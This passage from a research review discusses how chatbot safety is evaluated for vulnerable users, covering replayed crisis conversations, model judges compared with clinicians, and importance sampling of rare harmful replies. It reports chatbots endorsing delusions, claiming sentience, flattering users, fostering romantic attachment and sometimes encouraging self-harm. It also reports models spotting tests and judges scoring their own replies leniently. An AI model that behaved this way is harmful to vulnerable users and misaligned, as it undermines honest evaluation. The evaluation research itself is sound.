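The delusions in the real logs also differed from those of SIM-VAIL's simulated users with psychosis, whose profiles centre on a sense of threat. Nine of the 19 real people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the chatbot was conscious. Only three felt that someone was watching them. These volunteers had reported harm from a chatbot, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the counts do not show how common each theme is among all users with psychosis. But a test consisting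 mainly of users who feel persecuted would probably miss many of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged.

To analyse so many messages, Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviours and used a language model to detect each one. It flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their own messages, and claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%.

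Open statements about suicide were rare even in this group. The researchers confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, about one in 3,100 user messages, though the model may have missed vaguer ones. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Its responses to violent thoughts seem to have been worse, although the paper gives the share that encouraged violence as 17% in one passage and a third in another.

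The logs also contain evidence about reactions, which a simulated user can't provide. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and say romantic things.

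### Replaying real conversations

Replay avoids the need to invent a patient. The evaluator gives a model the opening of a real past conversation and scores its next reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 589 stretches of conversation from the logs of 18 people in the same collection. Each stretch was up to 20 messages long and showed at least one of 16 behaviours linked to delusional spirals.

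The tested model first receives only the user's first message from the stretch and writes a reply. A judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply, and the researchers then discard it. Next, the model receives the first message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and writes another reply. This continues to the end of the stretch, so the model always responds to what the person really wrote, but in a conversation that another chatbot had shaped. The result for each behaviour is the share of all scored replies that show it.

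| Share of replies | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Flattery and uncritical agreement | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Every model did better than the original transcripts on these four measures, though the size of the improvement varied widely. A version of Grok 4.20 still produced delusional content in 70% of replies. A model could also do well on one measure and poorly on another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B produced delusional content in about 13% of replies, but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies the judge checked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

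Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before each stretch of conversation, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. In GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages added about 4 percentage points of delusional content, even after the researchers controlled for how the original chatbot had behaved in those messages. This supports the view that short simulated conversations understate the danger to heavy users.

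The weakness of replay is that the user can't react to the new model. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a theory about faster-than-light travel, the next user message still comes from someone the old chatbot has just congratulated. A cautious model might never have let the conversation get that far. Replay is therefore good evidence of how a model would take over a conversation that has already gone wrong, but poor evidence of whether it would let one go wrong. Simulated users are better suited to testing the latter, if they react realistically.

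The 589 stretches also come from only 18 people, who contributed between 3 and 99 each. The main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the researchers left out one person at a time. This suggests that no single person determined the direction of the results, but the 18 people may still not be representative.

### Why GPT-4o did less harm the second time

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when Moore and colleagues ran it again on the same conversations, all four harmful behaviours fell by 42% to 46%. Much of the drop may come from how they chose the conversations. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in 40% of its possible replies to a certain message. If researchers keep only the cases in which it did so, the original transcripts will show a rate of 100%, while new replies from the same chatbot will show 40%. Moore and colleagues selected whole stretches of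 conversation instead of single replies, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. They say they expected a drop for this reason.

The original replies also came from more than one model. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of them, GPT-5 models wrote about 8%, and the model is unknown for 26%. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, so the rerun may have used a different version than a given person did.

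The rerun also lacked some things the app may have supplied, such as OpenAI's instructions to the model, memories of earlier conversations and everything before the 20 messages. If GPT-4o responds to longer histories as GPT-5.4 did, 300 earlier messages would add about 12 points of delusional content, or a third of the gap. Removing names may also have had an effect, because the software sometimes replaced them with full names and professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and could help a model detect that it is in a test.

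Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen stretches of the same logs would help to separate these explanations. Random choice would remove the effect of selection, so any remaining gap would have to come from the model version, the missing context or the altered names. Until someone does this, the fairest way to measure progress is to compare GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o. On delusional content, the rate fell from 50.3% to 15.6%, a large drop but smaller than the one from 86.2%.

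### How well replay forecasts real use

OpenAI has tested whether replaying old conversations with a new model predicts how that model behaves after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared. They fixed their final forecasts before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved with real users. Three of the 20 are close to the harms discussed here.

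| Per 100,000 replies | Previous model, in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecasts for delusional beliefs and self-harm were within a factor of two of the actual rates, which is respectable for events this rare. The forecast for emotional dependence was too low by a factor of three. In all three cases, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave the same as its predecessor would have given a slightly better answer. Replay did better when behaviour changed a lot. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half.

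Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and ChatGPT, while changes in what users wrote mattered less. If OpenAI struggled to recreate its own product, outside researchers who rerun GPT-4o through the developer interface will probably find it harder.

Replay also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave unusually well. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classed as tests nearly all of those from a set of coding, mathematics and alignment tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. The set included no simulated patients, so these results don't show how easily a chatbot can detect them.

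Researchers outside the AI companies can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on these conversations were off by a factor of about three on average. But WildChat is a poor source of long delusional conversations, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and people in a crisis may be less willing to have their chats published.

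### Adjusting simulated users with usage data

To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic extracted from their users' chats. Such patterns are a compromise between inventing patients and using private transcripts. Transluce also checked its simulators and judges using human labelling, automated diagnostics and data about real traffic.

Aggregate data is well suited to correcting the kind of errors *PSI-Bench* found. If real messages about low mood average 18 words and the simulated ones average 100, the evaluator can instruct the simulator to write shorter messages and then measure again. Data on what people ask for could also reveal a missing profile, such as the person with a theory of physics who wants help writing to a university.

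Simulated users who match real ones in average message length and topics may still react differently to a particular reply, because those averages don't measure reactions. Companies could also report how real users react. For example, they could report how often users who state a delusion drop the subject, argue or leave within three messages of the chatbot expressing doubt, and how often they do so after it agrees. Moore and colleagues calculated similar figures from only 19 logs. Companies have far more conversations and could publish such figures without releasing any messages, and evaluators could then check their simulated users' reactions against them.

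## How conversations are judged safe or unsafe

A test with simulated users or replayed chats produces transcripts, and a judge decides which contain failures. A stricter rubric raises the failure rate even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so the judge is usually a language model, and evaluators have to check that it scores roughly as clinicians would.

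### How one conversation gets its rating

The rubric of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, covers five aspects of a conversation: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of an AI. The ratings for each aspect, from best to worst, are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm". An aspect that never came up counts as "not relevant".

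Belli and colleagues derive these ratings from the judge's answers to up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, asked one at a time. Each question describes a failing, and the most serious failings come first. The first yes sets the rating for that aspect, and the judge moves on to the next aspect. A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge answers no to every question.

Suppose a user writes that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, gives her the number of a crisis line and suggests calling her sister. On the second aspect, confirming risk, the judge would proceed roughly like this:

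1. The judge has already found that the message hints at suicide, so the aspect is relevant.
2. Did the chatbot fail to ask clearly about suicidal thoughts or safety? Yes, it never asked.
3. The rating is "high potential for harm". The judge skips milder failings, such as repeating safety questions needlessly, and moves on to human care, where the same reply may do well.

One direct question from the chatbot would have changed the answer at step 2. After 200 conversations, the evaluator has the share of each rating on each aspect, or 20 numbers per chatbot.

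Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians apply an earlier version of the rubric to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Only 1.5% of their ratings recorded a failure to notice risk, but 53% recorded a failure to confirm it by asking the user. A single overall grade would have hidden this difference. The ratings are still coarse, because a chatbot that diagnoses the user and one that describes a suicide method both get "high potential for harm" on the same aspect.

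The question-by-question format replaced one in which the judge received the whole rubric at once and nobody could tell why it had chosen a rating. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early judge gave the same rating as a clinician only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the aspect being rated, and tended to be too lenient.

### Yes-or-no questions and ten-point scales

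SIM-VAIL's rubric describes both ends of each of its 1-to-10 scales and gives examples. A scale can register a reply that is slightly too flattering, or a conversation that gets a little worse with each turn, while a yes-or-no question registers nothing until a reply is bad enough to change the answer. But the difference between a 6 and a 7 is hard to define, and a developer who receives a 7 learns less about what to fix than one who learns that the chatbot never asked about suicide.

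Weilnhammer and colleagues reworded their rubric twice without changing its meaning, and the scores barely changed. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its scores could still be wrong.

Yes-or-no questions need judgement too. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote seven of them for assessing replies to users with psychosis. They compared the majority vote of three model judges with a human consensus, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. Deciding whether a reply embellishes a delusion takes more interpretation than checking it for a referral.

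### What the agreement figures mean

Percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, looks high whenever one answer is common. If two clinicians each call 10 of 100 conversations harmful but agree on only five of those, they also agree that 85 are harmless, so their agreement is 90%. But two people who each flagged 10% of conversations at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

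Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of conversations but would agree on 82% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Cohen's kappa is the usual version of this measure for two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for more. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

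Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, regardless of their general level. If one doctor always scores replies three points higher than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. The intraclass correlation, in its usual form, is lower when raters differ in this way. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or random error.

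| Source | Who is compared | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley | Clinicians with each other | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 |
| Bentley | Model judge with clinicians' consensus | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Doctors with each other | Correlation | 0.41 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Doctors with each other | Intraclass correlation | 0.31 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Doctors with model judge | Correlation | 0.49 |
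| OpenAI | Experts with each other | Percentage agreement | 71–77% |

After correcting for chance, OpenAI's experts appear to have agreed less than VERA-MH's clinicians. The clinicians used four ratings fairly evenly, so chance agreement was only about 28%. Any two of them agreed 83% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected score of roughly 0.77. OpenAI's experts had two options, desirable and undesirable. Their 71–77% agreement corresponds to a score of 0.42 to 0.54 if they rated half the replies desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated 80% desirable. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the actual split.

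The raters and their tasks differed as well. Bentley's six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together, rated whole conversations and received feedback after every 30. SIM-VAIL's 27 doctors came through a recruitment website and rated single exchanges. Ten named a specialty, and none of those was psychiatry. SIM-VAIL also sampled exchanges evenly across the judge's ten score levels, which tends to raise a correlation because very good and very bad replies are easy to rank.

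SIM-VAIL's judge agreed with doctors more than doctors agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.41), but this doesn't show that it judges better than a doctor. If two doctors share a view of what is harmful but make independent errors, a judge that matched their shared view perfectly would correlate with either of them at √0.41, or 0.64, which is well above the actual judge's 0.49. VERA-MH's judge reached 0.81 for a similar reason, because it was compared with a consensus of three clinicians, which contains fewer errors than one clinician's ratings. When Bentley treated the judge as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

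### When clinicians disagree

Averaging several clinicians' scores removes errors only if the clinicians are trying to measure the same thing. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide and least about replies on ADHD, although the difference was modest.

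Much of the disagreement arose because the psychiatrists applied different standards. When rating whether replies made the limits of AI clear, one psychiatrist gave a high mark only if a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. Another thought it enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2. A judge trained to reproduce the average, 3, would apply a standard that neither of them holds.

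A study of three psychiatrists can't show how common such disputes are, and an intraclass correlation also drops when the replies are all of similar quality. But the study helps explain why agreement is so much higher on VERA-MH, whose rubric settles many of these disputes in advance. For instance, the rubric rates a chatbot that never mentions being an AI as "suboptimal". Clinicians can apply that rule consistently whether or not they agree with it, so VERA-MH's agreement figure of 0.77 measures how clear the rubric is more than how far the profession agrees.

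Someone has to decide what counts as unsafe, and evaluators should publish those decisions as judgment calls. Where experts still disagree, evaluators can report the score under each standard. A chatbot that fails 4% of conversations by one psychiatrist's standard and 30% by another's has a different problem from one that fails 17% by both, even though their average scores are the same.

### Why good agreement can hide missed emergencies

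A judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss the cases that matter most. Suppose a chatbot encourages suicide in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge misses five of those but labels the rest correctly. It would agree with clinicians on 99.5% of conversations. Even its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.66, a level researchers conventionally call substantial.

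Evaluators therefore need to know the judge's sensitivity, the share of severe cases it catches. In Bentley's study, four model judges caught 77% to 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm". At 77% sensitivity, a test of *n* independent conversations with no recorded failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.9/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* it would support if the judge caught every severe case.

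That adjustment may be too small for the worst replies, because most of the severe ratings concerned omissions such as not asking about suicide. Only 10 of the clinicians' 270 ratings on the relevant aspect noted that a reply gave information about suicide methods, far too few to measure how reliably a judge spots it. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) compared four model judges with human experts and found that the judges generally inflated scores. They were reliable on how informative a reply was, but less so on whether it was safe.

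Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their judge on replies that a model had written to be as harmful or as harmless as possible. Given one of each, it typically scored the harmful one higher 98% of the time. This is a useful minimum test, but real failures are often mixed, such as a reply that urges the user to seek help and then supplies a farewell note. A better test would use a few hundred severe and borderline replies that clinicians had rated, and report the judge's sensitivity for each kind of harm.

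### Judges that score their relatives

A language model may favour replies that resemble its own. SIM-VAIL's main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, and two of the nine chatbots it scored were also Claude models. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score all 810 conversations again. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.91. Scores can correlate highly even when one judge is consistently more lenient, so the researchers also checked whether each judge scored its own company's chatbots more leniently. They found no such tendency overall, although the difference varied between the two companies.

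Four of the tested chatbots also served as judges, and they favoured their own replies. On average, each gave its own replies concern scores 0.9 points lower than the other three judges did. SIM-VAIL's whole-conversation scores avoid this bias because they came from Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine chatbots tested. The turn-by-turn scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the nine, so they avoid the bias only for the other eight. The earlier rerun of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, so it can't show whether a difference in scores came from a more lenient judge or a gentler simulated user. Rescoring the same transcripts with a different judge can isolate the judge's effect.

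Bentley found no clear sign that GPT-4o favoured its own responses when judging them, but still recommends pooling several judges. Pooling helps if the judges make different mistakes. In the study by Reese and colleagues, a jury of three models did no better than its best member (0.74 against 0.75). Judges from different companies may also miss the same problems, so agreement among them can't replace comparing their judgements with clinicians'.

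### Turning ten turns into one score

When a judge scores every turn, the evaluator still has to combine the scores. In this invented example, a score of 1 means harmless and 10 means clearly harmful.

| | Scores for turns 1 to 10 | Mean | Worst turn | Final turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1, 1, 1, 9, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Chatbot B | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 3.8 | 6 | 6 |

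Chatbot A looks safer than chatbot B when conversations are scored by their average or final turn, but less safe when they are scored by their worst turn. If A's fourth reply described a suicide method, the worst turn is the right measure, because A's good behaviour afterwards hardly matters. If the danger is a delusion that slowly hardens, B may be worse, because its conversation is most harmful at the end and still getting worse.

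A score based on the final turn depends on when the test stops. SIM-VAIL ends a conversation once the simulated user judges that the chatbot has failed, so a final-turn score would often just record that failure. Scoring the worst turn instead can make longer conversations look less safe, because they offer more chances for a bad turn.

Under VERA-MH, one bad reply anywhere in the conversation in effect determines the rating for harmful content. One clear question can be enough for confirming risk, even if it comes late. SIM-VAIL's judge scores the whole conversation as well as each turn, and the whole-conversation scores correlate at 0.87 with the mean of the turn scores. But when it scores a turn, the judge reads only that exchange, so it can't detect the repetition that matters in OCD, such as a harmless-looking reassurance given for the sixth time in a row.

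### Disputed replies and needless alarm

Some replies count as good under one rubric and as failures under another. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. It tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", suggests breathing exercises and invites him to keep talking. The reply would fail at least three of the criteria used by Reese and colleagues, who consider it unsafe to challenge a delusion, give advice beyond a referral or prolong the conversation. They argue that a challenge may send the user looking for more evidence, but they also cite guidance that clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Only evidence about how users react could settle whether challenging a delusion is safe.

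Fiction is difficult to judge because the same message could be part of a story or a symptom of illness. Reese and colleagues gave Llama a message, adapted from a clinical case, from someone who claimed to have magical powers and said green shadows were trying to kill them. The model treated the message as fantasy and suggested building a protective barrier. That reply would be fine in a game, but it is dangerous advice for someone who believes in the shadows. A story about suicide raises the same problem. A rubric could ask whether the chatbot checked who the story was about when the details resembled the user's life, and evaluators could report disputed cases separately. If 2% of replies are clearly unsafe and another 5% are disputed, reporting a range of 2% to 7% is more honest than reporting either figure alone.

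The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary sadness or religious belief as a crisis. A widower who says he can't stop crying, or a woman who says God told her to forgive her brother, may only need someone to listen. VERA-MH penalises a chatbot that flags risk where there is none by rating it "suboptimal but low potential for harm" on the first of five aspects and "not relevant" on the other four. SIM-VAIL's scale for stigma also covers treating normal emotions as illness.

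Whether the harm is low is debatable. One psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed worried about replies so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. Because users who are well vastly outnumber those in crisis, even a small rate of needless alarms affects many people.

A test that includes only ill users can't detect this mistake. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that their test had no healthy controls. A chatbot that answered every message with only a polite referral to a psychiatrist could meet all seven of their criteria, but it would also refer the widower and the woman who forgave her brother. Evaluators could pair each crisis message with an ordinary one in similar words, such as "I can't go on like this" from someone planning to die and from someone fed up with a commute. They could then report how often the chatbot misses a crisis and how often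 it treats an ordinary message as one.

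## Estimating very small failure probabilities before release

A harmful reply to a vulnerable user can be rare for two reasons. Few users are vulnerable, and the chatbot may handle nearly all of its conversations with them well. The two chances multiply. If people in a psychotic or manic state account for 0.07% of conversations, and the chatbot fails in 1 in 10,000 of those, the overall rate is

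0.0007 × 0.0001 = 0.00000007,

or 7 failures per 100 million conversations. A service with a billion conversations a week would produce about 70 such failures a week, yet a test of a million random conversations would most likely produce none.

Evaluators can get around the rarity of vulnerable users by choosing whom to test. The rarity of harmful responses remains even if every test user is in crisis, because it comes from randomness in how the model generates text.

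### How many draws plain sampling needs

The simplest way to measure a failure probability *p* is to draw *n* conversations and count the failures. Divided by *p*, to express it as a share of the rate itself, the usual standard error is roughly

relative error ≈ 1/√(*np*).

The precision of the estimate depends only on how many failures the test finds. About 100 failures bring the relative error down to 10%, and *n* draws produce *np* failures on average, so the test needs *n* = 100/*p* draws. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is 1 million draws. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 10 million draws.

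An evaluator who only wants to know the rate to within a factor of two needs about ten failures, and so a tenth of the samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) apparently uses this looser standard when it estimates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples.

In the opening example, measuring the overall rate to within 10% by testing random users would take 1.4 billion conversations. Testing only users in a psychotic or manic state would cut that to a million, but at ten turns each, a judge would still have to read ten million replies.

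OpenAI faces the same limit when it replays real conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skew, which is the basic idea of importance sampling.

### Drawing rare replies on purpose

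Let *x* be a possible reply to one fixed message, *P*(*x*) the chance that the target model writes it, and *h*(*x*) the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum over all possible replies:

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*).

Now take a second model that writes reply *x* with probability *Q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*x*) changes nothing:

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

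The right-hand side is an average over the second model's replies, with each failure weighted by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). An evaluator can therefore estimate it by drawing *k* replies from the second model, adding up the weights of those that fail, and dividing by *k*. This estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every failing reply that the target model can. Anyone with full access to both models can easily calculate the weights, because a language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes.

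In an invented example, a user writes that a neighbour is sending signals through the laundry. The target model fails once in 10,000 replies, either by agreeing or by voicing doubt and then helping the user write an accusation. The second model is an altered copy of the target that fails much more often.

| Reply | Chance in target model | Chance in altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees outright | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
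| Voices doubt, then helps with the accusation | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| Safe reply | 0.9999 | 0.80 | about 1.25, but not counted |

About 200 of 1,000 replies from the altered model fail. The estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Its relative error is about 6%. Plain sampling would need 2.5 million replies to reach the same precision.

The method works this well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose it agrees outright in 20% of replies but gives the second kind of bad reply in only 0.01%. The weights are then 0.0001 and 0.8. A test of 1,000 replies will usually contain about 200 of the first kind and none of the second, giving an estimate of 0.00002, which is five times too low. In about one test in ten, a single reply of the second kind appears and raises the estimate to 0.00082, which is eight times too high. The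 average over many tests is still correct, but almost every test is wrong, and the low results look stable.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. It is a danger with mental-health failures because a model that agrees with everything is probably easier to make than one that reproduces mixed replies, such as voicing doubt and then helping.

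Wu and Hilton (2024) had already stated the general problem clearly in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They varied the input and fixed the model's reply to each input, so their version is closer to the case of a rare user than to that of a rare reply. They asked how often random strings of text would make three tiny models produce one particular word or part of a word next. To find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

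Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-word outputs are unrealistic, since a developer could filter out a forbidden word, and that the harms people worry about involve long passages.

### Drawing rare users on purpose

Testing many vulnerable users and then weighting the results by their true share is the same calculation applied to people. Say an evaluator runs 1,000 conversations with simulated users in a psychotic or manic state and 1,000 with everyone else. The first group makes up half the test but 0.07% of real users, so each of its failures gets a weight of 0.0007/0.5, or 0.0014. Each failure in the second group gets a weight of 0.9993/0.5, or about 2. If the model fails 300 times with the first group and once with the second, the overall failure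 rate is

(300 × 0.0014 + 1 × 2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

That overall figure is very imprecise because most of it comes from a single failure. The rate for the vulnerable group is much more precise, at 30% plus or minus about 3 percentage points. Enriching a test with vulnerable users therefore works well for measuring what happens to them but poorly for measuring the overall average.

The true shares have to come from live data, because the evaluator chose the proportions in the test and a simulator can't supply the real ones. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, a 2026 audit, had four language models fill in a standard depression questionnaire as members of various demographic groups. Every model overstated depression in every group. Of the simulated adults, 55% scored between 5 and 9, compared with 15% of real adults. About 77% of real adults score 4 or below. Yet the simulated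 people chose the most severe answer to a question less than a quarter as often as real people do. Weights taken from these models would overstate mild illness and might still understate the most serious cases.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses live data instead. It combines OpenAI's figure for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with estimates of how often the chatbot's replies are undesirable. The estimated number of harmful replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million between two periods, even though the replies had improved, because many more people were using chatbots. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's figures also apply to other companies' users.

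Importance sampling is much less exact for people than for replies. The evaluator can look up how likely a model is to write a given reply, but nobody knows how likely a real person is to write a given message. Weights can therefore correct the proportions of broad groups but not the way a simulated member of a group behaves. Weilnhammer and colleagues also told their simulated users to provoke failures, and weights cannot correct for that instruction because nobody knows how much more often those users cause failures than real ones do.

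Evaluators can still search more efficiently within a group if failures cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method runs a first batch, finds which details occur in the failures, draws those details more often in the next batch, and repeats. It then weights the results to correct for this oversampling, and includes some ordinary draws to keep the weights from becoming too large. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

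VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, already randomly assigns its simulated users traits such as isolation and money trouble, so an evaluator could apply the same procedure to those traits. The savings would probably be smaller than for arithmetic, because a program can check arithmetic answers and because Kim and colleagues reported results only for combinations of model and problem that produced enough failures to study.

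### What 10,000 replies to one request revealed

Angell and colleagues made the most direct measurement of rare replies and found that the chance of harm on any one try was often tiny. Among the four models that started below 2%, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

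Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even when a model never fails. If the judge makes false alarms equally often with every model, Olmo's lower figure means they can account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 replies each time. They sampled from an altered copy of each model that was more likely to give harmful replies. They tried different strengths of alteration and blends with the original, then chose the version they expected to give the steadiest estimates. A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the copy less like the original, so the weights that correct for the difference vary more.

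The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. If the method worked as well for conversations, the opening example would need between 50,000 and 100,000 conversations instead of a million.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a check of 10,000 plain samples contains one failure on average and often none, so it can't show whether the importance sampling estimate is right. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values are less reliable at such low rates, and they left out requests for which plain sampling found no failure.

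Their experiment on sycophancy is closer to mental-health harm because the users asked for nothing forbidden. They gave two models 20 leading questions, such as whether the model agreed that nine-to-five work schedules were outdated, and another model scored the replies for excessive agreement and praise. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage where sycophantic replies were rarest. This shows that the method can work for faults of tone as well as forbidden answers. However, agreeing about work schedules is very different from endorsing a delusion, and the altered copy would have to reproduce the specific ways a chatbot endorses delusions.

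Rewording a request often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, which may be the most important result for evaluators. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to trick the target model. For one request, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of failing from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

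Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, but a check with fresh samples confirmed that the effect is large. In 100 tries at each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

If one wording in 25 fails 28% of the time and the others almost never do, the average failure rate is about 1%. If the original wording is one of the other 24, an evaluator who tested only that wording would conclude that the model was practically safe, however many times they ran the test. People in crisis phrase the same thought in many ways, so an evaluator with a fixed budget should usually try more wordings before sampling more replies to each one.

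### Forecasting the worst case in a larger deployment

Importance sampling measures the risk of the messages in the test, but a released chatbot will receive many more, some of them riskier than any the evaluator tried. Jones and colleagues use only the riskiest messages in a small test to forecast how risky the worst messages after release will be.

They begin by estimating the elicitation probability *p* of each test message, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then turn each probability into a score:

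*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with the probability but spreads out very small probabilities, so 1 in 10,000 becomes −2.22 and 1 in 1,000 becomes −1.93.

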